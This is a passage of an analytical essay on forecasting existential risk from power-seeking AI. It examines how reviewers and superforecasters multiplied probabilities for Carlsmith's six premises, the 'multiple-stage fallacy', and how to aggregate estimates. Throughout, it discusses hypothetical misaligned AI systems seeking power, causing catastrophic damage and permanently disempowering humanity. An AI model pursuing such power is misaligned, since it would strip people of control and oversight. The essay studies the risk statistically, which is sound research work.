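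After the reviews came out, Garfinkel commented under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. He confirmed that his answers implied 0.4%, but said he was a little surprised by how low it was and would have predicted "closer to a couple percent" at the time. If that means 2%, his expectation was 4.9 times his product, a gap of about 1.6 in log-odds. This is nearly twice Kokotajlo's gap, though the table shows no gap for Garfinkel.

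His original answers give some support to this recollection. He described himself as "somewhat more 'optimistic'" than Carlsmith, whose estimate was 5%. That description fits an estimate of about 2% better than one of 0.4%, which is less than a twelfth of Carlsmith's. But he may have been thinking in percentage points, in which case 0.4% and 5% are not far apart.

The 2% is still a weak measurement. Garfinkel reported it after seeing the product of his six numbers, and with Carlsmith's 5% as a reference point. He may also have meant only that he expected the numbers to multiply to about 2%. People do misjudge products of several numbers, and if he did, he could have been surprised by the result without having a separate view of the risk.

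If Garfinkel did have a separate view, the missing factor of five could have come from premises 4 and 5, which he had complained were hard to judge separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a laboratory leak or the collapse of one valuable company, and these have very different implications for the chance of losing control altogether. He would have preferred to skip premise 4 and estimate disempowerment directly. The table offers some support for this. The first anonymous reviewer gave the two premises 10% and 90%, and Aschenbrenner gave them 65% and 20%. Their individual numbers differ widely but multiply to 9% and 13%, so they nearly agree about the combined step.

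Merging the two premises could not have closed Garfinkel's gap on its own. His numbers for them multiply to 15%, and with his other four answers unchanged, the merged premise would have to be 74% for the total to reach 2%. Smaller increases to several answers would close the gap more easily. Raising premises 3 to 5 from 15%, 50% and 30% to 30%, 65% and 55% would bring his total to 1.9%. Someone with his general outlook might have given each of these higher answers, so a multiple-stage bias could account for the gap. But if he still believed his original answers after reconsidering them, then his 2% needed correcting instead.

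Garfinkel was sympathetic to the idea that having so many steps had created some downward bias, even if the argument does have many necessary parts. Carlsmith replied that he was sympathetic to it too and was thinking about how to address it. Garfinkel did not revise the steps or the total, but his comment is the most informative of the three because he was a sceptic with no evident reason to want a higher number.

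### Kokotajlo's 65 percent

Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, is the only reviewer whose published total contradicts his steps. His six probabilities multiply to 43.5%, but he published a total of 65%, which is 1.5 times as high, a gap of 0.88 in log-odds. In the discussion under the reviews, he posted a graph of what multiplying his six numbers would imply and said his real view was "somewhat more pessimistic, for reasons relating to the multiple-stage fallacy".

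So Kokotajlo corrected the total but not the steps. To hold the higher figure consistently, he would have to raise some of the steps or count catastrophes that bypass a premise. If those catastrophes explained the whole difference, they would make up a third of his 65%, which is less than the half that Carlsmith had treated as a rough maximum. But Kokotajlo attributed the difference to the fallacy, and the form had asked only about scenarios in which all six premises hold.

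Reaching a total of 65% by raising the steps would take more than a small adjustment. With premise 1 at 77%, the other five would need to average nearly 97%. He had given them 90%, 75%, 90%, 95% and 98%. Raising premise 3, the lowest of these, to 100% would bring the product only to 58%.

Kokotajlo did have a specific reason to think that the steps were connected. He believed that many people's optimism depends on "warning shots", meaning early AI failures that are bad enough to alarm everyone but not fatal. Warning shots could help people take alignment seriously, avoid deploying dangerous systems and regain control after an accident. If none came, people would be worse placed at all of these stages. An estimator who lowers the risk at each stage because warning shots might come has to raise it again for the later stages once the earlier ones have gone badly, as with the negligent dam operator.

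Another of his reasons was to give some weight to the views of people even more pessimistic than he was, which someone can do without finding fault with any particular step. The 65% may therefore combine a correction for bias with an allowance for other people's opinions, and the table doesn't show how much each contributed. Kokotajlo already thought that multiplying steps gives totals that are too low, so he would have adjusted his upwards whether or not it was too low. His gap is therefore poor evidence that the bias exists, because it reflects his belief that it does.

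### Soares's 77 percent, and 69 percent

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave 85%, 95% and 95% for the three-premise version of the argument, which multiply to 77%. He said that most of the remaining chance of survival came from possibly having more time than he expected. He then called these numbers "a bit too low" for two reasons. He had estimated quickly and probably hadn't allowed enough for the multiple-stage fallacy, and he expected some catastrophes that don't satisfy all three premises, mainly because someone deploys a dangerous system unintentionally. Only the first reason involves a fault in multiplying. Soares gave no higher figure, so we don't know how far above 77% his overall estimate would be.

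He tried a small experiment on himself. He guessed that estimating all six premises would give a product below his three-step answer of 77%, then assigned them 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, to the nearest five points, which gives 69%. The three-step answer is 1.11 times the six-step one, a difference of 0.39 in log-odds.

The result fits Soares's theory, but the difference comes from only two places. The first is premise 3, which he put at 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one. Because he had made premise 2 certain, he was in effect answering the same question twice, so an extra step can't explain the different answers. The second is the final part of the chain, where a single 95% became 95% × 95% × 100%, or 90%. Rounding could explain this. Two steps of 97.5% multiply to 95%, but a person working in multiples of five has to call each of them either 95% or 100%. Soares also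 expected this result before he began. When Carlsmith tested himself in his appendix, the short version had come out slightly lower than the long one, the opposite of Soares's result.

In Soares's view, staged estimates generally come out low because people who try to look reasonably uncertain give each step a probability near 50%. An argument with n steps then tends towards a probability of 1 in 2^n, which is about 1.5% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He pointed out that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of these two figures, and he worried that the report's probabilities mostly reflected its format.

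The reviewers' numbers only partly fit this. Ten of them gave a definite figure for each of the first five premises, and only two of those fifty figures are 95% or higher (Kokotajlo's for disempowerment and Wallace's for a trillion dollars of damage). Apparently people either avoid the top of the scale or are unsure about most of these questions. But the format did not push everyone towards 1.5%, since the nine reviewers who completed all six steps have products ranging from 0.00002% to 44%.

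A reader who commented under the published reviews described a related problem. The reader argued that giving a step 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it off the list, since the effect is the same. But anyone can add steps such as "the vacuum of space has not collapsed in the meantime", and a modest person who gives ten such steps 99% each lowers the total by about 10% for no reason. The reader's solution was to merge the last three premises, as Soares had done.

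### Warning shots and the fifth premise

In his exchange with Carlsmith, Soares argued that most AI systems that reach premise 4 would go on to premise 5, because an AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage but can't kill everyone occupies a narrow range of ability that developers might pass through very quickly. He also expected people to waste any warning they got. His example was COVID-19, which he called a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics. It had not led governments to stop research that makes viruses more dangerous.

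Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought some warnings would change behaviour. If an AI crashed the financial system and killed 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone stopped it, he could imagine research bans and countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares accepted that this might be enough, but he didn't expect an accident of that size because he thought it fell within too narrow a range of possible outcomes.

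Carlsmith was sympathetic to the point about the narrow range. He said he had been thinking about revising premise 5 to reflect a closer connection between worlds with a trillion dollars of damage and worlds where humanity loses control completely. Critics of staged estimates ask for examples like this, where a particular conditional probability may be too low for a stated reason. For example, raising premise 5 from 40% to 60% would raise his product from 5.1% to 7.7%. Reaching the estimates of his most pessimistic reviewers would take several corrections of that size.

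### Whether catastrophe or survival needs more things to happen

Soares's deeper objection was that Carlsmith had multiplied probabilities for the wrong outcome. Carlsmith treats catastrophe as conjunctive, meaning that all six premises have to be true, and survival as disjunctive, meaning that one false premise is enough. His "positive" versions, which ask for the chance that things go well, keep this arrangement. An uncertain person who gave each step about even odds would arrive at a survival probability near 63 in 64 with six steps or 7 in 8 with three, so the 95% chance of survival these versions gave did not reassure Soares.

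Soares proposed multiplying the probabilities of the conditions for survival instead. To survive until 2070, humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that deals with alignment competently. A person trying to be suitably uncertain might give these 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares said that these were not his own numbers. He was showing that an equally modest person can reach 5% or 77.5% depending on which outcome has to satisfy the list of conditions. He therefore thought that someone who multiplies towards catastrophe should also multiply towards survival and try to reconcile the two results.

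Carlsmith answered that some arguments really are conjunctive. One example is the prediction that next New Year's Day a person will be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them, shortly after they win the lottery. Fear of a fallacy shouldn't stop anyone from multiplying those probabilities. In his view, each argument has a true degree of conjunctiveness, and the skill lies in dividing it into steps that show that degree without adding to it. If one hidden factor drives several steps, it should become its own step. For example, in the forecast of Trump's nomination that had prompted Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster could have asked directly how likely it was that Trump was a very effective campaigner.

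For AI, Carlsmith thought three steps were close to the minimum: advanced AI has to arrive, aligning it has to be difficult, and people have to fail. Reasonable people could be uncertain about each step for largely separate reasons. He looked for hidden causes that might connect the steps and suggested very fast AI progress, general incompetence in society, and the possibility that Yudkowsky is right about most things. The last would connect our evidence about the steps, not the steps themselves. Whether alignment is easy doesn't depend on when AI arrives, but learning that Yudkowsky was right about one would be a reason to trust him on the other.

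He also found a weakness in the survival argument. Its product, 22.5%, is the chance of survival only if humanity needs all three conditions, which is far from certain. People might manage with less than 20 years, or a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. Humanity would also survive this danger until 2070, however hard alignment is, if nobody built advanced AI before then. In his review, Soares put the chance that nobody would build it by then at 15%, and Carlsmith put it at 35%.

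A short calculation shows what the two accounts disagree about. Suppose that humanity always survives when all three conditions hold, and survives with probability q when at least one fails. Total survival is then

0.225 + 0.775 × q

For this to equal Carlsmith's 95%, q has to be about 94%. Someone who accepts both the illustrative 22.5% and a 5% risk must believe that humanity would nearly always survive even with too little time, a hard problem or a poor research culture. That may be too optimistic, but it is a debatable claim about AI and society, and the number of steps on either list does not settle it.

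In his reply, which Rob Bensinger summarised for publication, Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but maintained that survival was the conjunctive outcome in this case. He argued that listing many ways to survive would push up Carlsmith's survival probability unless Carlsmith was unusually good at making his conditional probabilities extreme enough, and he saw no sign of that. Neither changed the other's mind on the main question, although Carlsmith found the request for a conjunctive account of survival helpful and said he wanted to work out a version he could endorse.

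### Lifland's "win conditions"

Lifland raised a similar complaint but did not treat survival as a fixed list of requirements. He thought people should ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, much as players of strategy board games often aim for a win condition, a position from which they can be fairly confident of winning later. One such state would be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe AI systems monitoring for dangerous ones while alignment research continues. Carlsmith's premises are instead about whether a particular disaster will happen, and Lifland thought this led people to underestimate the risk.

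He gave two reasons. First, readers of the premises tend to picture one AI system, or one group of systems, and ask whether it will take over, but the danger continues for as long as anyone else can build another. If twenty developers each had an independent 5% chance of releasing a system that caused a disaster, the chance that at least one of them did would be 64%, even though each developer looks safe alone. Second, people are often reluctant to give high probabilities. A step such as "some deployed system causes great damage" may deserve a very high probability because so many people would have to avoid it, but 95% feels overconfident.

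In principle, the framing makes no difference, since a person with consistent beliefs would give matching answers to both questions. Lifland accepted this. His claim was psychological, that the framing affects which considerations people remember when they fill in the numbers, and he offered no experiment to support it. Carlsmith agreed that a state in which nobody deploys a catastrophic system is important and that the report could have emphasised it more. But he objected that asking about good futures in general would bring in too many other issues, including people misusing well-behaved AI, mediocre outcomes without any obvious disaster, and dangers unrelated to AI. Lifland replied that even someone interested only in obvious catastrophes has to know which states would be stable enough to prevent them.

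Despite his complaint, Lifland kept 30%, the product of his own six numbers, as his estimate for scenarios in which all the premises hold. He also gave 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe caused by AI. This range is 0.23 to 0.44 higher in log-odds, but it includes catastrophes that don't require all the premises to hold, which could explain the whole difference.

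## Combining many people's numbers: Froolow's simulation and the order of averaging

For most of Carlsmith's reviewers, multiplying the probabilities they gave for each step produces almost the same number as their overall estimate. Combining the reviewers' numbers can still produce a large gap in either direction, depending on whether one averages before or after multiplying and whether one uses the mean or the median.

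Nine reviewers gave a definite probability for all six premises. Suppose that each of them fully believes the product of their own steps, so that no individual has a gap. There are still four different totals for the group:

| Method | Group total |
|---|---|
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the median of the products | 3.5% |
| Take the mean answer for each step, then multiply | 5.6% |
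| Take the median answer for each step, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Multiply each reviewer's steps, then take the mean of the products | 11.2% |

With means throughout, the overall figure is 11.2% and the product is 5.6%, a gap of 0.76 in log-odds. With medians, the overall figure is 3.5% and the product is 9.6%, a gap of −1.07. Kokotajlo's gap was 0.88.

The mean of the products is three times the median because two high estimates, Kokotajlo's 44% and Lifland's 30%, make up 73% of the sum. The median is Tarsney's 3.5%, and it would be the same if Kokotajlo's product were 99%.

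The mean of the products is also twice the product of the means, because the same people tended to give high answers at several steps. For two steps with answers x and y, the relationship is

mean(x × y) = mean(x) × mean(y) + covariance(x, y)

The covariance is positive when people who give a high x also tend to give a high y. Drawing each step's answer from a randomly chosen reviewer would break this link and give 5.6% on average, compared with 11.2% when each reviewer's six answers are kept together. Thorstad's very low answers at premises 3 and 5 account for part of the difference, but without him the figures are still 7.8% and 12.6%.

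Medians also mislead because people put their low answers at different steps, so the medians hide many of them. The six medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%, and their product is 9.6%. This is the estimate of an imaginary reviewer with no unusually low answer, but most of the real reviewers gave at least one. The first anonymous reviewer, for example, was well above the median on premises 1, 3 and 5 but gave premise 4 only 10%, for a product of 2.3%. Six of the nine real reviewers had products below 9.6%. The product of the means is also below 9.6%, because a few low answers pull five of the six means below the medians. At premise 3, Thorstad's 0.1% lowers the mean from 59% to 52%.

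An interactive model that other researchers built from Carlsmith's premises gives 9.15% as the median across reviewers. This is close to the product of the medians and far from the median of the products, so the model probably takes the median of each step before multiplying. The order also matters when interpreting the medians of the superforecasters who later reviewed Carlsmith's report.

### Correlated answers and dependent events

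A 2023 analysis converted the reviewers' answers to log-odds and calculated the correlation between every pair of premises. Thirteen of the 15 correlations were positive. If each correlation were independently as likely to be negative as positive, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

The author told readers to put almost no trust in that 0.4%. The 15 correlations are not independent of one another, and even if chance would rarely produce such a result, that doesn't make chance an equally unlikely explanation for it. The author also wondered whether the post would have included the calculation if it had come out the other way. The treatment of Soares is another weakness. Soares gave a single 95% for premises 2 and 3 together and another for premises 4 to 6 together. The author split each figure evenly among its premises, which automatically made Soares high on all five. The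 pattern doesn't depend entirely on that choice, because among the nine reviewers with complete answers, the correlation between premises 3 and 5 is 0.93, or 0.79 without Thorstad.

General beliefs that affect several answers at once could explain this. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps will tend to think that alignment is hard and that a dangerous system could take over quickly. Someone who thinks that society rarely resists strong incentives will give high probabilities for premises 2 and 4. The analysis argues that people don't revise such beliefs enough when they imagine the earlier premises coming true.

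The author compared sceptics to a trader who loses money betting against the market on Microsoft, then Walmart, then Pfizer. Even with a separate reason for each bet, the trader should hesitate before betting against the market on Boeing, because it has been right three times. A sceptic who imagines the first three premises coming true should likewise put more trust in the people who expected them to. That is hard to do, because the sceptic can know that other people were right without knowing how to think as they do.

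But correlation between people's answers is different from dependence between events. In the dam example, suppose one engineer is sure the operator is careful and gives 5% for jammed gates and 10% for failed sirens. Another is sure the operator is negligent and gives 35% and 50%. Their answers are perfectly correlated, but neither has made a mistake in conditioning, because for someone who knows the operator, a jammed gate is no further evidence about the sirens. Now suppose ten engineers know nothing about the operator and all use the general figures of 20% and 30%. Their answers can't be correlated, because they are all the same, but all ten engineers have ignored that a jammed gate is evidence of a negligent operator. The correlations between the reviewers' answers therefore suggest that some reviewers were generally more optimistic than others, but don't show that any one of them conditioned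 badly.

The correlation does matter to an outsider who has to combine the answers. If the first two engineers are equally likely to be right about the operator, the correct chance that a record storm leads to both failures is 9%, the mean of their products. Averaging each step first gives 20% × 30%, or 6%.

### Forty-two respondents and 5,000 mixtures

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* is an essay in which Alex Bates combined a larger group's answers using a method that discards this correlation. Bates, a health economist who posts online as Froolow, wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a charitable funder that put the risk at 15%. He surveyed 42 readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Fourteen considered themselves at least marginally expert.

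His questions followed Carlsmith's premises with some changes. Respondents had to assume that somebody invents artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, so there was no step for feasibility and no 2070 deadline. Bates wanted only the risk from AI that escapes control, so he added a step for the probability that nobody deliberately gives the AGI a catastrophic task. The average answers were:

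- strong incentives to build and use AGI: 97.2%
- aligned systems initially much harder to build: 72.8%
- no deliberately catastrophic task: 62.5%
- exposure to inputs that give the AGI power to do great damage: 85.1%
- permanent disempowerment of humanity: 57.0%
- disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 87.2%

Bates calculated these averages as geometric means of odds, by averaging the log-odds and converting the result back into a probability. Because answers of 0% and 100% have no finite log-odds, he changed them to 1% and 99%. In a reply to Froolow's *AI Risk Microdynamics Survey* (2022), the post that invited people to take part, Thomas Kwa said he had answered 70% for disempowerment but thought the question wasn't phrased quite right. Bates also acknowledged that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant.

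Froolow took his simulation method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations when the universe should contain many. In each of 5,000 runs, the computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps and multiplied the answers, so a run could combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of disempowerment.

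About 51% of the runs gave a risk below 3%, and about 5% gave a risk of 50% or more. The ordinary mean was 9.65%. Bates's headline figure was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, though he thought the spread of results mattered more than any single number. He concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%. Open Philanthropy later gave the essay a third prize of $25,000 in its own contest, but noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

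### The respondents' direct estimates

Bates also asked respondents directly for the probability that out-of-control AGI causes a catastrophe. Their average answer was 23.2%, fairly close to the 18.7% he got by multiplying the average answers for the steps. For the experts, the direct average was 39.1% and the product was 29.6%. These gaps are only 0.27 and 0.42 in log-odds. Bates described the responses as "quite internally valid".

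This comparison averages the steps before multiplying, so it hides what individual people did. When a reader asked about this in the discussion of the essay, Bates multiplied each respondent's own six answers and then averaged the products. The result was far lower:

| Figure for all respondents | Geometric mean of odds | Ordinary mean |
|---|---|---|
| Direct estimates | 23.2% | |
| Each respondent's own product | 2.3% | 17.3% |
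| Simulated mixtures of different people's steps | 1.6% | 9.65% |

The gap between 23.2% and 2.3% is 2.55 in log-odds, nearly three times Kokotajlo's gap. Both figures come from averaging log-odds, so this gap is also the average of the individual gaps, apart from the effect of some missing answers. On average, a respondent's direct estimate had about 13 times the odds of the product of that person's step estimates.

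A few very low products could account for much of that. Ten respondents gave at least one step a probability below 10%, and one of them did so for four steps. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, the simulation's geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Individual respondents' products are probably sensitive to extreme answers too.

Bates believed that people intuitively misjudge chains of conditional probabilities. They feel that a chain with many likely steps and one unlikely step must be at least fairly likely, when it can't be more likely than its least likely step. If he was right, the direct estimates were too high, and the individual products support his theory better than the simulation does. But the multiple-stage fallacy would produce the same gap by making the products too low. Respondents may also have included routes to catastrophe that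 the steps omit, such as one in a world where aligned systems are no harder to build.

### Does uncertainty about the steps lower the risk?

Bates drew a stronger conclusion from his simulation, that people overestimate the risk because they expect high and low answers to cancel out. He gave the example of four draws of 60% followed by one of 10%, which multiply to about 1.3%. Even if the sixth and last step is certain, the product stays at 1.3%, so a high answer can't make up for the low one.

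The asymmetry lowers the median but doesn't change the mean. Suppose two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 20% or 100%, independently of the other, so each has a mean of 60%. The four equally likely products are 4%, 20%, 20% and 100%. Their median is 20%, but their mean is 36%, which is 60% × 60%. Someone who doesn't know which case applies should put the probability of both events at 36%, the same answer they would get by ignoring the spread and multiplying the means. If the steps are positively correlated, the right answer is higher.

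For the same reason, finding the mean doesn't require a simulation. A reader pointed this out, and when Bates multiplied the ordinary means of the steps, he got 9.74%, almost the same as the simulation's 9.65%.

Readers also objected that decisions depend on the mean. One imagined a gamble won only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, with no way to tell which. The chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, with a mean of 25%. If a win pays $80 and a loss costs $20, the gamble is worth $5 on average. The geometric mean of odds is just under 10%, and anyone relying on it would decline the gamble.

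A similar dispute arose in the comments on Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*. Zach Stein-Perlman thought the headline should have been the mean, 9.7%. Ted Sanders objected to the comparison with the Fermi paradox. He argued that the expected number of civilisations can be large even when there is a good chance that none exist, whereas averaging several possible probabilities just gives another probability. After rereading the essay, Sanders found it more reasonable, since Bates was combining different people's forecasts and hadn't divided up a single probability arbitrarily.

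Forecasters disagree about how to combine such forecasts. If one expert says 1% and another says 10%, the geometric mean of odds is 3.2% and the ordinary mean is 5.5%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* recommends the ordinary mean. Jaime Sevilla, who also commented on the contest results, defended the geometric mean because it has performed best in predicting complex events. He added that if one expert in ten is alarmed, the ordinary mean can't fall below a tenth of that expert's estimate, however low the other estimates are.

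Sevilla thought the main problem was treating the steps as independent, and would have combined each forecaster's total instead. For Bates's respondents, that gives 2.3% if the total is the product of their steps and 23.2% if it is their direct estimate. Choosing a better average therefore doesn't settle whether to use multiplied steps or overall judgments.

### Bates's replies

Bates replied that he had only a weak preference about which average to use, and that any single number leaves out the spread. He compared this to buying a house with a 10% chance of catching fire each year, then learning that houses wired by one electrician have a 50% chance and all the others 1%. It is then worth finding out who did the wiring, because the owner of a dangerous house should replace the wiring and the owner of a safe one can save on insurance. This is a good reason to study which kind of world we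 live in, and Bates wanted funders to do so. But until the buyer finds out, the chance of a fire is a weighted mean of 50% and 1%.

The survey may not measure that kind of spread. One reader gave the example of two people who both put the risk at 50%. One thinks survival depends on something like a coin toss, while the other thinks alignment is either very easy, with a 1% risk, or very hard, with a 99% risk. Both would give the same answer, so the simulation can't distinguish them. It shows how much the respondents disagree with one another, which may be very different from how much the danger varies across the worlds they consider possible.

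Bates acknowledged that his method was "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". He found more correlation among his respondents' answers than expected by chance, mostly involving the alignment step. He compared the simulation with the results of multiplying each respondent's own answers together, and estimated that assuming independence might have cut the result by about half. He considered an error of that size tolerable when the uncertainty spans orders of magnitude.

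An example from another reader shows how large the effect could be. Aida gives all six steps 10% and Bjorn gives them all 99%, so Aida's product is one in a million and Bjorn's is 94%, with a mean of 47%. If a computer instead picks one of their answers at random for each step, the mean falls to 2.6%. Of the 64 equally likely combinations, 62 match neither person's view. If Bjorn is right about the first few steps, that is also reason to trust him on the rest, but the simulation still weights their answers equally at every step.

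Another critic objected, much as Soares had to Carlsmith, that the model lists only steps that must all happen for a catastrophe to occur. Simulating a list of conditions for survival instead would tend to produce many worlds with a low chance of survival, and the critic expected this to overestimate the risk as badly as the original list underestimated it. Bates answered that Carlsmith's was the only suitable model with numbers he had found, and that people who saw the risk differently should publish their own. He had also merged some of Carlsmith's steps to leave four, which made very low risks somewhat less common but hardly changed the geometric mean. All four steps still had to happen for a catastrophe to occur, so this test didn't answer the objection.

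## Good Judgment's superforecasters: 0.2 percent multiplied, 1 percent stated

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters working through the forecasting company Good Judgment also gave probabilities for Carlsmith's six premises. Superforecasters are people with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Future Fund, whose contest Bates had entered, started the project. Open Philanthropy took over with a $231,000 contract after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that had backed the fund. The contract also covered forecasts of when AGI will arrive and how likely it is to end humanity or permanently limit its potential.

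Good Judgment classed ten of the forecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. They worked alone in the first round. Good Judgment then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other superforecasters joined. In May 2023 it reopened the questions for final updates. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts at that point.

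| | Carlsmith, 2021 | First round, median | May 2023, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the figures above | 5.1% | 0.89% | 0.21% |
| Stated total | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

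The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises. Their probabilities for these multiply to 42%, and his to 21%. They were far more optimistic about the other three. Once dangerous systems are easier to build than safe ones, Carlsmith's numbers give a 25% chance of existential catastrophe and theirs give 0.5%. Their probability for premise 5 is lower than his by a factor of eight, and their probabilities for premises 4 and 6 are each lower by a factor of about 2.5.

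In May 2023, the stated total was 4.8 times the product, a gap of 1.57 in log-odds. The stated total was also higher than the 0.5% that the first five medians imply for disempowerment of any kind, catastrophic or not. In the first round, however, the stated total was lower than the product, with a gap of −1.09 in log-odds. Between the two rounds, the product fell by three quarters and the stated total more than tripled.

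### How medians could produce the whole gap

Like the earlier reviewers' medians, the six May medians together may not match any one person's view. In an extreme hypothetical case, three forecasters all give 80%, 90% and 58% for the first three premises, and each forecaster's total is exactly the product of their own steps.

| | Premise 4 | Premise 5 | Premise 6 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 50% | 5% | 100% | 1.04% |
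| Forecaster B | 25% | 25% | 40% | 1.04% |
| Forecaster C | 10% | 1% | 5% | 0.002% |
| Median | 25% | 5% | 40% | 1.04% |

This group's medians match Good Judgment's for all six premises and multiply to 0.21%, but its median total is 1.04%. The group shows the full fivefold gap even though nobody in it has made an error.

The first round shows roughly how large the effect is among real forecasters. Eighteen of the 21 gave definite numbers for every premise and for the total. Their median product was 0.2%, close to their median total of about 0.25%. The product of the whole group's medians was 0.89%, more than four times the median product. Multiplying medians therefore distorted the first-round result by nearly as much as the entire May gap, but in the opposite direction. Carlsmith published individual forecasts only for the first round, so the same check isn't possible for May.

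Premise 6 shows why the medians were so unstable. Of the 20 forecasters who gave it a definite number, eleven said 75% or more and the other nine said 50% or less. The median was 20% among AI experts and 96.5% among non-experts. When a group is this divided, the median can move a long way if a few people join or change their minds, and here it fell from 76.5% to 40%.

The later rounds may also have contributed to the gap. A forecaster persuaded by a colleague that the overall risk was higher could have raised the total without changing the six premises. If newcomers didn't answer every question, the medians for premise 5 and for the total would come from different groups of people, which could also have contributed.

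### Each forecaster's product and total

The superforecasters completed a survey very similar to the one Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had completed, with an added question about whether multiplying had changed their estimate, and in which direction.

The question improved on the earlier form, but the forecasters answered it after multiplying, so a direct estimate could only be a guess at what they would have thought otherwise. The question also gave reasons why the product might be too low but none why a direct estimate might be too high. Carlsmith's account of the results doesn't include a count of the answers. His table of first-round forecasts partly fills this gap, because it shows which forecasters gave totals that differed from their own products.

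All figures here are percentages, and the products come from multiplying the published answers.

| Forecaster | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Product | Stated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 80 | 90 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 |
| Expert 2 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 90 | 60 | 70 | 30 | 70 | 98 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| Expert 4 | 67.5 | 72 | 70 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 0.007 | 5 |
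| Expert 5 | 70 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 12 | 20 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Expert 6 | 9 | 95 | 50 | 2 | 50 | 95 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Expert 7 | 80 | 95 | 80 | 20 | 33 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Expert 8 | 35 | 100 | 100 | 0.001 | 1 | 50 | 0.000002 | 0.000002 |
| Expert 9 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 40 | 15 | 10 | 0.41 | 15 |
| Expert 10 | 91.5 | 89 | 49 | 0.054 | 29 | 78 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Non-expert 1 | 60 | 95 | 50 | 50 | 20 | 98 | 2.8 | 5 |
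| Non-expert 2 | 5 | 50 | 50 | 25 | 40 | 95 | 0.12 | 0.1 |
| Non-expert 3 | 60 | 70 | 5 | 60 | 1 | 95 | 0.01 | less than 1 |
| Non-expert 4 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 30 | 50 | 0.38 | 0.4 |
| Non-expert 5 | 90 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4 | 100 | 0.23 | 0.2 |
| Non-expert 6 | 85 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 20 | 99 | 16 | 12 |
| Non-expert 7 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 35 | 20 | 99 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Non-expert 8 | 15 | 20 | none | 5 | below 0.5 | below 0.5, or 5 | incomplete | well below 0.5 |
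| Non-expert 9 | 90 | 99 | 50 | 15 | 1 | 75 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Non-expert 10 | 90 | 82 | 10 | 3 | 0.5 | 20 | 0.0002 | 20 or around 0 |
| Non-expert 11 | 35 | 85 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 99 | 0.29 | 0.3 |

Of the 18 forecasters who gave definite numbers throughout, 13 gave totals that match the product of their steps, apart from rounding. Four gave higher totals and one gave a lower one. The pattern was similar among Carlsmith's earlier reviewers, probably because most people in both groups multiplied.

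Expert 8's total of 0.000002%, or one in 50 million, almost certainly came from multiplying the steps, because few people have intuitions precise enough to produce such a number. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, the earlier reviewers' form, Open Philanthropy suggested thinking of probabilities as bets. Someone who considers an event less than 10% likely would rather bet on one face of a ten-sided die than on the event, if either bet could win $10,000. Similarly, if the prizes were equal and both could be collected, Expert 8 should prefer a lottery ticket with a one-in-40-million chance of winning to a bet on AI catastrophe.

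A forecaster whose total matched the product could still have answered "yes" to the question about multiplying. Someone could report the product as the total and still say that a direct estimate would have been higher, as Garfinkel did after his review came out. The 13 matches are therefore weak evidence about how many people felt such a difference.

The two largest gaps may come from misread questions. Expert 4's total of 5% is 700 times the product, and Expert 9's 15% is 37 times the product. These gaps, 6.6 and 3.8 in log-odds, are much larger than any among Carlsmith's earlier reviewers. All four of the higher totals also break the conjunction rule, because each exceeds the product of the same forecaster's first five answers. Expert 4 put the chance that the first four premises all hold at 2.4%, but the chance that all six hold at 5%. Expert 9 put the chance for the first five at 4.1%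 and for all six at 15%.

But each of these totals equals that forecaster's answer for premise 5. Either forecaster may have answered premise 5 with an overall probability of disempowerment, then repeated it as the overall probability of catastrophe. Expert 4, who declined to make the review public, gave 7%, 5% and 6% for premises 4, 5 and 6, which look more like three attempts at the overall risk than three conditional probabilities. If this explanation is right, confusion about what the questions meant is enough to explain the large gaps, without the multiple-stage fallacy or an exaggerated overall judgment.

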